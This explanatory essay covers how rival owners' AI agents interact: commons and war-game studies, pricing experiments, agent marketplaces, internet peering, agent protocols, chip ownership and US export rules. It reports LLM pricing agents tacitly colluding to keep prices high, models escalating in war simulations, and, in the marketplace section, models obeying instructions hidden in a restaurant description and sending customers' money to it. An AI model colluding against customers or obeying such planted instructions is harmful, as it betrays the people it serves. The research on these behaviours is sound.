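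But knowing the consequences doesn't always help. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) compared eleven models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4.1, on a similar game and on reasoning tests about it, such as calculating how fast the resource grows back. GPT-4o and o3 did well on both. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and o4-mini answered several of the tests nearly perfectly but exhausted the resource sooner. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites other experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even though they would have given up nothing by doing so.

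Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, asked whether generosity can spread from one generation of agents to the next. Each agent starts with 10 units. The game pairs agents at random, and one agent in each pair can see the other's reputation before deciding how many units, if any, to give it. The recipient gets twice the amount given, so a gift of 4 units adds 4 to the total, but the giver gets nothing back from that exchange. After the last round, the higher-scoring half survive, and new agents learn from the survivors' strategies.

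Populations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became generous, even though the game rewards individuals and not groups. Heylighen and Campbell expected selfish members to win under those conditions. The Claude populations ended up significantly richer than populations of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o. All three played by the same rules, so the difference must come from how their developers made them.

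### Groups with mixed models

All these games test peaceful coexistence, but mostly among copies of one model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which also uses the lake game, gives a reason for this design. If the models differed in ability, some agents might lead, defer or exploit others, and the researchers couldn't isolate the effect they wanted to study. Rival owners would usually have different models, though, so these complications would arise among their agents.

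*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) put models from rival companies together in groups of six to play a collective-risk game, in which players pay into a common fund and may all lose their savings if it falls short. Groups made up only of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 100%, as did every group that combined it with xAI's Grok 4.20. Groups that combined it with the Chinese model Qwen3-235B averaged 9%. Mixed groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 and the same Qwen model ranged from 23% with one Claude agent to 100% with five.

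An owner therefore can't judge how its agent will get on with other agents by testing it against copies of itself. The models tested were also mostly small and cheap, and their developers' strongest models might behave differently.

### Eight countries and a crisis

Simulated wars are a harsher test of coexistence. In a 2024 study summarised by Hammond and colleagues, Rivera and colleagues put AI agents in charge of eight imaginary countries, using the same model for every country in a given game. All five models tested escalated in some form, even when the game began without a crisis and peaceful options were available. Arms races developed quickly. Hammond and colleagues also cite studies in which language models responded more aggressively than people in military simulations and made inconsistent decisions in crises.

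The five models are now several generations old, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often current models would escalate. It also left out generals, voters and allies, who can all slow a government down. But it is some evidence against the hope that copies of one model would trust each other simply because they are copies. Armed forces are already interested in using language models, and the American company Palantir sells military planning software that uses them.

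Hammond and colleagues also see possible benefits. A reliable AI could consider more options than a tired commander and better estimate its own uncertainty. It could also monitor an agreement or act as a mediator.

### Agents that keep prices high

In some experiments, the agents cooperate when they are supposed to compete. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each of two competing firms an agent that set its price 300 times. Each unit cost 1 to make. In a single round, the firms would charge 1.47 if each maximized its own profit given the other's price, and 1.92 if one owner set both prices to maximize their combined profit.

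The agents could see both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds but could not message each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion of collusion, and they were not told that their competitor was a machine.

Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 agents play 21 pricing games under each of two versions of their instructions. Prices rose above the competitive level under both. Agents told that a lower price usually sells more charged about 1.69 on average. Agents whose instructions instead repeated the importance of profit made nearly as much as a monopolist would. An owner could easily choose the profit-focused instructions without meaning any harm.

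The agents wrote notes to themselves, sometimes warning against price wars. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset games to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. Agents also tended to respond to a competitor's price cut by charging less for several rounds, much as a player using tit for tat punishes one who stops cooperating.

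Better models haven't removed the problem. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average. The firms' profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

The two agents coexist peacefully, and both owners benefit. To someone who looked only at the agents, they would seem a model of good relations between rivals. But the customers pay for this peace and have no say in it, much as African rulers had no say at the Berlin Conference.

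Other agents have colluded without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents acting for firms that sell several products decide how much of each to supply, and they divide the market between them. Two bakeries might do the same if one stopped selling cakes and the other stopped selling bread, so that neither faced competition for what it still sold.

### The same model, high prices or low

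How an owner sets up an agent can matter more than which model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied two firms that sell identical goods, where the cheaper firm gets every customer. It mostly used Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

In one set-up, the agents chose a price every round and saw the full record of both firms' prices. They kept prices high, and consumers received only $15 of every $100 of benefit from the trade. In the other, the agents saw summaries of their own results but not their competitor's prices, and updated their plans only every 25 or 50 rounds. Competition then drove prices down, and consumers received $95.

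When Bichler and colleagues put two different kinds of agent in the same market, prices stayed well above cost whether or not the second agent could see the first one's prices, so hiding competitors' prices may not be enough to protect customers. In the game where the second agent could see them, the first charged the highest permitted price throughout the last 100 rounds. The second matched that price two-thirds of the time and charged slightly less otherwise, earning 66% of the profit. When it couldn't see the first agent's prices, it earned 71%, although average prices were lower.

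Bichler and colleagues ran each of these mixed markets only once, so the percentages could differ in another run. They also found that adding competitors doesn't always lower prices. Three agents of the first kind kept undercutting each other and then raising prices again, while four settled at the maximum price.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two patient agents of the same kind kept prices high, but that collusion weakened when the agents differed. A difference in model size alone did not weaken it. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, so the agents of a powerful owner and a weak one could still collude against their owners' customers.

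### Whether the stronger agent gets the better deal

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial market, built by Microsoft researchers, in which customers' AI agents shop for restaurant meals and building work sold by businesses' agents. The researchers ran it with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The agents could search, exchange messages, make offers and pay, so they were compatible enough to trade.

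An order was worth twice the average price of its items to the customer, but only if everything was right. If a meal usually costs $15, a correct order would be worth $30, so a customer who paid $12 for it would gain $18. If a dish were missing, the customer would lose the $12. When the search gave agents the three best businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers.

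Agents did worse when they had more to choose from. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was on its lowest reasoning setting, so it might have done better on a higher one.

Every model also tended strongly to accept the first offer it received, which won between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimated that being quick made a business 10 to 30 times as likely to be chosen. In a real market, an owner with fast machines could profit from this without offering better food.

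Some agents were also easy to manipulate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected when a restaurant invented awards or hid instructions to the customer's agent in its description. Both tactics influenced GPT-4o and two smaller models, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their customers' money to the dishonest restaurant.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real people's belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and received $100 each. Their agents then traded without asking them for approval. In the version whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

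Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus agents made about two more deals on average. Comparing items that sold more than once, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

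The extra deals may have benefited both sides, but the price differences only moved money from one person to another, so the price advantage would have disappeared if everybody had upgraded to Opus. Owners may therefore feel pressure to pay for better agents just to keep up, like the trees in Heylighen and Campbell's example that have to grow taller.

People hardly noticed when they had the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. They could see all four sets of results when they chose, whereas an ordinary customer would see only one and would find it even harder to spot a bad deal.

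Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference once Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. But the participants were colleagues, and all the agents came from one company. A business that wanted to exploit strangers would have more to gain from tough tactics and might find more effective ones.

A more sophisticated agent doesn't always win. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, agents based on Gemini took 71–72% of the profit against several older kinds of pricing program, mainly by undercutting them while they were still learning. But a program that used full information about its competitor's prices took 71% of the profit against a Gemini agent, by staying one or two price steps below the agent's high price and taking its customers.

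### Machines that trained alone

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that such failures come from the way developers build AI. Solipsism is the view that only one's own mind exists. The paper uses the word for training and testing a system on things that don't react to it, such as a fixed collection of text or a set of exam questions.

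Once an AI system is in use, people, institutions and other AIs adapt to it. In one example, three booking systems reserve more restaurant tables than their users need, to be sure of getting one. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Although each system does its own job perfectly, by the end of the evening hundreds of people have nowhere to eat, and restaurants that were officially full have empty tables.

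They argue that this gets worse as AI gets better. The more thoroughly a system exploits a pattern in people's behavior, the more reason those people have to change what they do, and the pattern disappears. A superintelligence that had learned only from a world that didn't change would therefore be very good at its tasks but bad at living with others.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a superintelligence might not be able to predict how everyone would react, because its arrival would create situations with no precedent to learn from, and people may change their plans when they know an AI is predicting them. They add that even a perfect prediction wouldn't settle what should happen when people disagree about values. An AI that decided for everyone would take away their chance to object.

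Some of the experiments fit this argument well. Agents that reasoned well often still failed to save a shared resource, and Gemini Flash-Lite agents scored perfectly with each other but very poorly with Qwen agents. The pricing experiments are harder to fit, because agents trained in this supposedly solitary way can evidently take account of others. One of Bichler and colleagues' agents matched a simple competitor's price from the third round on and followed it up to the maximum. Others turned down a quick profit because they expected a competitor to retaliate.

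Trivedi and colleagues could reply that high prices are a bad outcome for society, and that by cooperation they mean the process by which a society finds good outcomes and avoids bad ones. That would preserve their conclusion, but make it about cooperation that benefits society rather than the agents' ability to cooperate with each other. The agents had that ability, and used it against their customers. Training them among other agents might improve both kinds of cooperation. To test the theory, somebody would need to compare two otherwise similar models, one trained alone and one trained among others that adapt to it. None of these experiments made that comparison.

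Trivedi and colleagues also reject the idea that competition will produce cooperative AI without special effort. They point out that this requires repeated dealings between partners who can recognise each other, and that AI agents often deal anonymously. But the pricing agents did meet the same competitor repeatedly, which made it easier to keep prices up, so repeated dealings help the participants whether or not they benefit anyone else.

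### When rival models are alike

Models from competing companies resemble each other more than their owners' rivalry would suggest. Trivedi and colleagues cite research by Jiang and colleagues in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. This isn't very surprising, because developers train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways.

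Similarity can help agents coordinate. The drivers from the first experiment did well until the researchers taught them different rules. Agents might also reason about how similar they are. In the game about sharing security flaws, suppose an agent thinks there is a chance *r* that the other will make the same choice. It then expects 3*r* points from sharing and 5 − 4*r* from hiding, so sharing is better if *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

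Philosophers disagree about whether this is good reasoning, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, and hiding earns more whatever the other does. Agents don't seem to rely on it much. In simulations, copies of the same model emptied lakes and started arms races, although they may not have known they were dealing with copies.

But similar models can also fail at the same time. Suppose a bank checks payments for fraud with three companies' models, each of which misses 10% of frauds. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one fraud in a thousand. If they all make the same mistakes, they miss one in ten, and the second and third models add nothing. In Microsoft's market, models from several companies all accepted the first offer too readily, so a customer couldn't have avoided the problem by switching to a competitor.

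Models that write similarly may still behave differently, however. Claude, Gemini and GPT differed greatly in generosity when Vallinder and Hughes tested them.

### From games to real owners

The best evidence from a real market is older than these language models. Many German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017. According to research cited by Hammond and colleagues, this raised profit margins by 28% in places with two competing stations, and by 9% across all places with competition. If a station had been making 10 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add 2.8 cents. Real drivers paid for the higher margins, but researchers could observe only the prices and had to infer what the algorithms were doing.

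In the games, researchers can see everything the agents do, but the owners are mostly imaginary. A real airline would notice if its agent started a ruinous price war, and could rewrite the agent's instructions or switch the agent off. Real owners also have reputations to protect and can sign contracts. But they have much more at stake than researchers, and may give their agents harsher instructions. A few hundred rounds between two imaginary firms can show that agents can keep prices high, but not how often agents working for real firms will do so.

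Businesses are starting to supply better evidence. Fish and colleagues note that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. A US Justice Department official warned in 2026 that a company can't excuse itself by blaming its model. But American law against price-fixing punishes agreements between competitors, and high prices alone don't prove an agreement. If two companies' agents have never exchanged a message, prosecutors will have very little evidence of one.

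## Shared standards and divided control of hardware

Agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages, but most of their work for their owners depends on messages that cross networks owned by many rival companies. The internet is the largest example of machines with rival owners working together. It has run on commercial terms since the 1990s, so there is a long record of how owners behave when money depends on a connection.

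### How separate networks make one internet

More than 70,000 networks make up the internet. They belong to phone companies, universities, banks, governments and firms such as Google, and nobody runs the whole. Each network has a number and its own blocks of addresses. Its routers, the machines that forward traffic, use a shared standard, the Border Gateway Protocol, to announce which addresses they can reach. A neighbouring network can add its own number to the announcement and pass it on. A router in Nairobi can thus receive a route to a hospital in Oslo through networks 7, 12 and 30 without having a map of the whole internet.

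The owner of each network decides which announcements to pass on, mostly for financial reasons. Under a transit agreement, a network pays a larger one to carry its traffic to and from everywhere else. Under a peering agreement, two networks exchange traffic between their own customers, usually for free. A network won't normally carry traffic from one of its peers to another, because neither would be paying for it.

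Suppose two internet providers compete for the same households, and each pays a transit company $4,000 a month to carry the traffic between them. A direct cable would cost each provider $1,000 a month. If they lay it, each saves $3,000 a month and the transit company loses $8,000 a month in revenue, but the two providers still compete as hard as before.

Until 1995 the main American internet backbone was NSFNET, a government programme that barred most commercial traffic. In 1991 three companies, PSINet, UUNET and CERFnet, set up their own exchange and agreed to accept each other's traffic without charge. Commercial networks took over completely when the government closed NSFNET. Packet Clearing House, a nonprofit that supports internet exchanges, surveyed almost two million peering agreements in 2016 and found that more than 99.9% had no written contract. Either side can disconnect if the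 other behaves badly, so rivals who expect to keep exchanging traffic seldom need a court to enforce their agreements.

### Who needs the connection more

Connecting two networks can benefit both but matter far more to one. Suppose a small network has 100 users, a large one has 900, and each user gets 1 point for every other person they can reach.

| | Separate | Connected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
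| **Small network's users** | 9,900 | 99,900 | 90,000 |
| **Large network's users** | 809,100 | 899,100 | 90,000 |

The two gains are equal, but the small network's total rises tenfold and the large network's by only 11%. If the two disconnect, the small network's users have a strong reason to switch to the large one, whose owner would collect their fees. The large network can therefore make a more credible threat to leave, and may demand payment to stay. Large carriers usually peer for free only with networks of about their own size.

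The American carriers Level 3 and Cogent exchanged traffic for free, but came to disagree about whether they were equals. Level 3 complained that Cogent sent it much more traffic than it took in return, and wanted Cogent to pay. Cogent refused, and on 5 October 2005 Level 3 cut the connection. Customers who had only Level 3 could no longer reach customers who had only Cogent.

Other carriers had cables to both networks and could have carried the traffic, but nobody had paid them to. Cogent could have bought transit from one of them, but that would have conceded that it should pay. Instead, it offered a year of free service to Level 3 customers who were cut off from its network. Level 3 restored the connection after two days to give customers time to make other arrangements. Before the end of the month, the companies agreed to keep exchanging traffic for free, with payments if either failed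 to meet certain conditions.

The two companies disagreed about how to divide the gain from connecting, but both wanted that gain, which is probably why the break was so short.

### Common protocols for agents

AI companies have built shared connections of the same kind. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a set of rules for how AI applications get a list of what an outside service can do, such as search a calendar, and then send it requests. Connecting ten AI applications to 1,000 services takes 1,010 connectors with a common protocol, one for each application and each service, instead of 10,000, one for each pair.

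OpenAI adopted MCP, the protocol of its rival Anthropic, in March 2025, and Google announced its support soon after. Google also published Agent2Agent, a protocol for agents to deal with one another, and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also backed the new body. By then Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public MCP servers, the programs through which services receive agents' requests.

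Anthropic had good commercial reasons to give MCP away. A company that builds on a rival's standard risks the rival later changing it to suit itself, and a shared foundation makes that harder. Every service that adopted MCP also made Anthropic's own agents more useful, and the protocol contains nothing that would help OpenAI build a better model.

### Whose agents may enter

A protocol helps an agent enter a service only if the service's owner wants to admit it. The AI company Perplexity offers a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to add a label to the assistant's requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

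Amazon sued in November 2025 under the main federal law against computer hacking and a similar California law. The following March, a federal judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's store. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought customers' permission to enter their accounts made no difference because Amazon had not given the assistant permission.

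On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban, holding that the assistant's users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* called this the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents can legally use online platforms on their users' behalf. Amazon tried again, but on 10 September the court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

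The judges limited their decision to the facts before them and set no general rule for AI agents, Retail Insight Network reported. They ruled only on a temporary ban, not the whole lawsuit. They also didn't order Amazon to help the assistant, so Amazon can still try to detect and block it.

Amazon argued that the assistant put customers' accounts at risk. Perplexity answered that Amazon mainly wanted people to see its advertisements, which an agent does not look at. Both could be right. Amazon earned more than $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle would threaten some of that. Amazon also helps fund the foundation that maintains MCP. This is consistent, since Amazon gains when agents can reach other companies' services but may lose when a rival's agent comes between it and its own customers. Its position is roughly that of the large network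 in the table above.

### Who has the chips

Anyone can copy a protocol for free, but advanced chips are expensive and scarce, and very few companies have many of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google alone held about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. It also estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

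Nobody publishes a full list of who has bought which chips, so Epoch AI's researchers estimate ownership for *AI Chip Owners*. They start with chipmakers' reported revenue, then divide the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports of large purchases. They convert different chips to a common unit by comparing how many simple calculations each can do per second at its peak. A million of Google's latest chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million H100s. Peak speed is a crude measure, because two chips with the same rating can perform very differently on real work. The researchers repeat the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and report the middle result and a range.

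These figures credit a rented chip to the company that rents it out. The figures change a lot if the owner is instead whoever decides what a machine does. OpenAI and Anthropic legally own very little of the hardware they use, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) ranks them first and third among the five developers it covers.

| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 (millions of H100s) | 90% range | Whose chips |
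|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Mostly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Mostly Amazon and Google |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly its own |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own group |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Google DeepMind used less than a third of Google's chips, and the rest served search, advertising and outside customers, including Anthropic. SpaceX has since started renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, which both compete with its AI division.

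China's share of the world's computing power depends on what we count. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100s, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 for the smuggled chips, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median raises the share to about 8%. Customs and production records, which track chips rather than their buyers, suggest that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to China and 72% to the United States. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counted chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and put the share at about an eighth.

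American companies are far ahead even by the highest of these figures. But the differences matter for policy because stopping each way of getting chips requires a different kind of rule. Until late 2026, American export controls covered the sale of advanced chips to China but not most rentals.

### The American rule on rented chips

Previously, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia and use them over the internet. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had told companies that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant change of policy.

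The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know that the data centre gives a company with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* converts that amount to about 760 H100s. OpenAI was using roughly 2,300 times as much at the end of 2025, so the rule covers far more than the training of the largest models.

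National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes how the Bureau tried to prevent evasion. The rule adds together data centres that share work, so a company can't stay under the limit by renting 500 chips in each of ten places. It also covers renting through a middleman, and data centre operators that take on a Chinese customer years after buying the chips. Suppliers must treat an operator's refusal to name its customers as a warning sign. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, though American companies that report them monthly are exempt.

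The rule still has gaps. A Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia, since the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expected officials to deal with this. The rule also exempts computing that a company uses only to recommend things such as videos. A data centre could use the same chips to train a language model at other times, and an inspector would find this hard to prove.

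ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of the computing power available to Chinese companies, but a third of what they could use to train the most advanced models, because rented chips are in larger groups. Using a model, it also estimates that for every tenth of this rented power the rule actually stops, Chinese companies will, by the end of 2028, be a little over a month later in reaching a given amount of computing power. If the rule stopped half, the delay would be five or six months. These figures are rough. In April, ChinaTalk put the rented share of the total at more than a third.

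The first reported effects are on two Chinese laboratories. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, says that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to increase from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Its next major model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had already missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and the rule could delay the release until 2027.

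The rule can't have caused that first delay, since it had only just taken effect. One of the sources partly blamed American companies' efforts to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to distillation attempts, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. The White House had accused Moonshot in July of improperly using both Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot has said that K3's gains came from changes to the model's design.

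Chips and distillation matter at different stages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that other models' answers mostly help developers refine a model they already have, while a new flagship needs a huge amount of computing for its basic training. We should therefore expect most of the rule's effect to come later, and we can tell little from the November evidence about how large it will be. Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

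Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, but thinks China may eventually become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions because its developers now have more reason to use Chinese chips. Relying on those chips will be difficult, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

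### What Trump and Xi did and didn't write down

The United States also announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, Axios reported. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the month the chip rule took effect. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

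The most specific promise came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that in its published summary of the meeting. The agreement Bessent described covers far more weapons, but without a written text, either side can later interpret "involved" in its own way.

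Writing it down would not have solved the harder problem of checking compliance. An inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether an officer approves each strike, and its owner could change the approval process with a software update. The channel for incidents requires much less of the two governments. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers by accident, both governments would want to establish quickly that it wasn't an attack, and neither would give up a military advantage by using the channel.

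### A joint warning about cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, fierce commercial rivals, published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, sooner than they had planned.

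In the game described at the start of this debate, two companies that find security flaws either share them or hide them. Anthropic and OpenAI did some of each. They told the US government first and then warned everybody, but they didn't name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They lose little by giving the warning, and they need it to work because both do business over connections that these algorithms protect. If customers stopped trusting online payments, neither company would gain an advantage over the other.

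The secrecy keeps the methods away from criminals, which is reason enough for it, but it also gives the few governments that know the details an advantage over the rest. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, was able to confirm that the discovery was real. A government that heard of it from the newspapers knows only that it should change its codes quickly. Outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy is meant to keep the methods from criminals and how much to preserve that advantage, because it would look the same either way.

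### When owners share and when they withhold

Owners tend to share what makes a connection more valuable, such as routing rules, agent protocols and warnings about common dangers, but withhold what determines who is stronger, such as the best chips and the methods behind the best models.

The pattern would be true by definition if we decided afterwards that whatever an owner withheld must have been important for power. A fairer test is to look for owners who sell their rivals something that clearly matters for relative strength, and there are several. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and SpaceX rents them to both companies. The US government relaxed its controls in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for some sales of advanced chips to China, ten months before the government moved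 against renting.

Google has good reason to rent chips to Anthropic. If it refused, Amazon or another cloud company could take the business, and Google would lose the rent without holding Anthropic back for long. Google also owns part of Anthropic. Withholding chips makes sense only for an owner who can stop others from supplying similar ones. The US government largely can, because almost all advanced chips depend on American technology and so fall under its rules. But American companies lose sales when the government withholds chips, which helps explain why its policy changed direction within a year.

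Connections aren't always shared either. Amazon fought to keep a rival's agent out of its store, and Level 3 cut off a carrier it regarded as smaller. In both cases, the owner with more customers thought the connection helped the other company more. Distillation creates a similar problem for AI developers, who have to answer customers' questions to make money but can't easily tell a customer from a competitor collecting training data. When Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder, Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta, according to one of the Reuters sources.

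## How rivalry and unity would each shape technology in the long run

A laboratory that gave up distillation because its staff thought it was wrong would probably fall behind competitors that kept using it. Over decades or centuries, such pressure could determine which technologies spread and which disappear. A single authority could resist the pressure, but nobody could then overrule its decisions about which technologies to keep.

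### Competition as a selector of technologies

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe explained how the pressure works. Technological determinism is the idea that technology follows a path of its own and reshapes society along the way. Many scholars dismiss it because people argued over designs and chose between them in the history of almost any invention. Dafoe argued that both views can be right at different scales. An engineer or a government has real choices over a few years, but over centuries military and economic competition narrows those choices, because societies that turn down a powerful weapon or a productive machine tend to lose ground to those that adopt it.

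Rivalry can spread a technology that nobody wants. Suppose ten countries would all prefer a world without autonomous drones, but one of them builds some anyway. If the drones win wars, the other nine must build them too or risk losing territory to a country that has them. A historian who found drones everywhere a century later might wrongly conclude that people had liked them.

Japan could hold back gun technology only while it had no rivals. The Tokugawa shoguns ended more than a century of civil war in the early 1600s and then restricted gun-making. They faced no serious enemy at home or abroad, so they could let gun technology stand still for two hundred years. American warships arrived in 1853, and within twenty years Japan had a conscript army with modern rifles.

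Bertram argued similarly about whole societies in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, holding that rivalry between states gives those with more advanced technology a better chance of survival. A backward society can still last a long time if it is lucky or hard to reach. Some statistical evidence also supports the general idea. Countries have adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states, and the shifts in power came before the changes in adoption. This fits Dafoe's mechanism, but it is better evidence that rivalry speeds up adoption than that it overrides people's preferences.

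Competition also leaves many questions undecided, because it settles a question only when one answer gives its users a large advantage over everyone else. For example, France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, and neither country has come to dominate the other.

### Colonists selected for speed

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applied the same logic to the settlement of space. In his model, colonists send small craft called "seeds" to "oases" such as stars. A seed that lands grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever lands first keeps it. The colonies want different things and are too far apart to control one another.

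Suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light between stars 50 light years apart, so each flight takes 100 years. One group of colonists spends 400 years at each star, building and enjoying cities, before it launches again, so it advances 50 light years every 500 years. A second group launches after only 100 years, so it advances the same distance every 200 years. After 100,000 years, the builders could have reached stars 10,000 light years from home, but the second group would be 25,000 light years out. The builders would find almost every star beyond their own neighbourhood taken or stripped.

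Hanson concluded that the frontier would eventually be occupied by the colonists who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. On average, only one of the seeds launched from each star would survive to found a new colony. If an average of two survived, colonists could give up some of that growth in the number of colonies to travel faster, and those who did would pull ahead.

They would also devote many resources to protecting their seeds. Suppose dust destroys seeds at a constant rate per light year, and only one plain seed in a trillion survives the trip. A seed tough enough to travel twice as far at the same risk has a one in a million chance of surviving. Doubling its toughness again raises the chance to one in a thousand. On average, as many seeds would therefore survive from a thousand of the toughest as from a trillion plain ones.

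This race need not start early. If the economy at home doubles every ten years, colonists who wait ten years can launch twice as many seeds, so Hanson expected even colonists selected for speed to stay until growth slowed. Once they left, they would use up whatever supported fast growth and move on. He compared them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Anyone who fell behind but still had their ancestors' tastes would chase the frontier instead of building a lasting civilisation.

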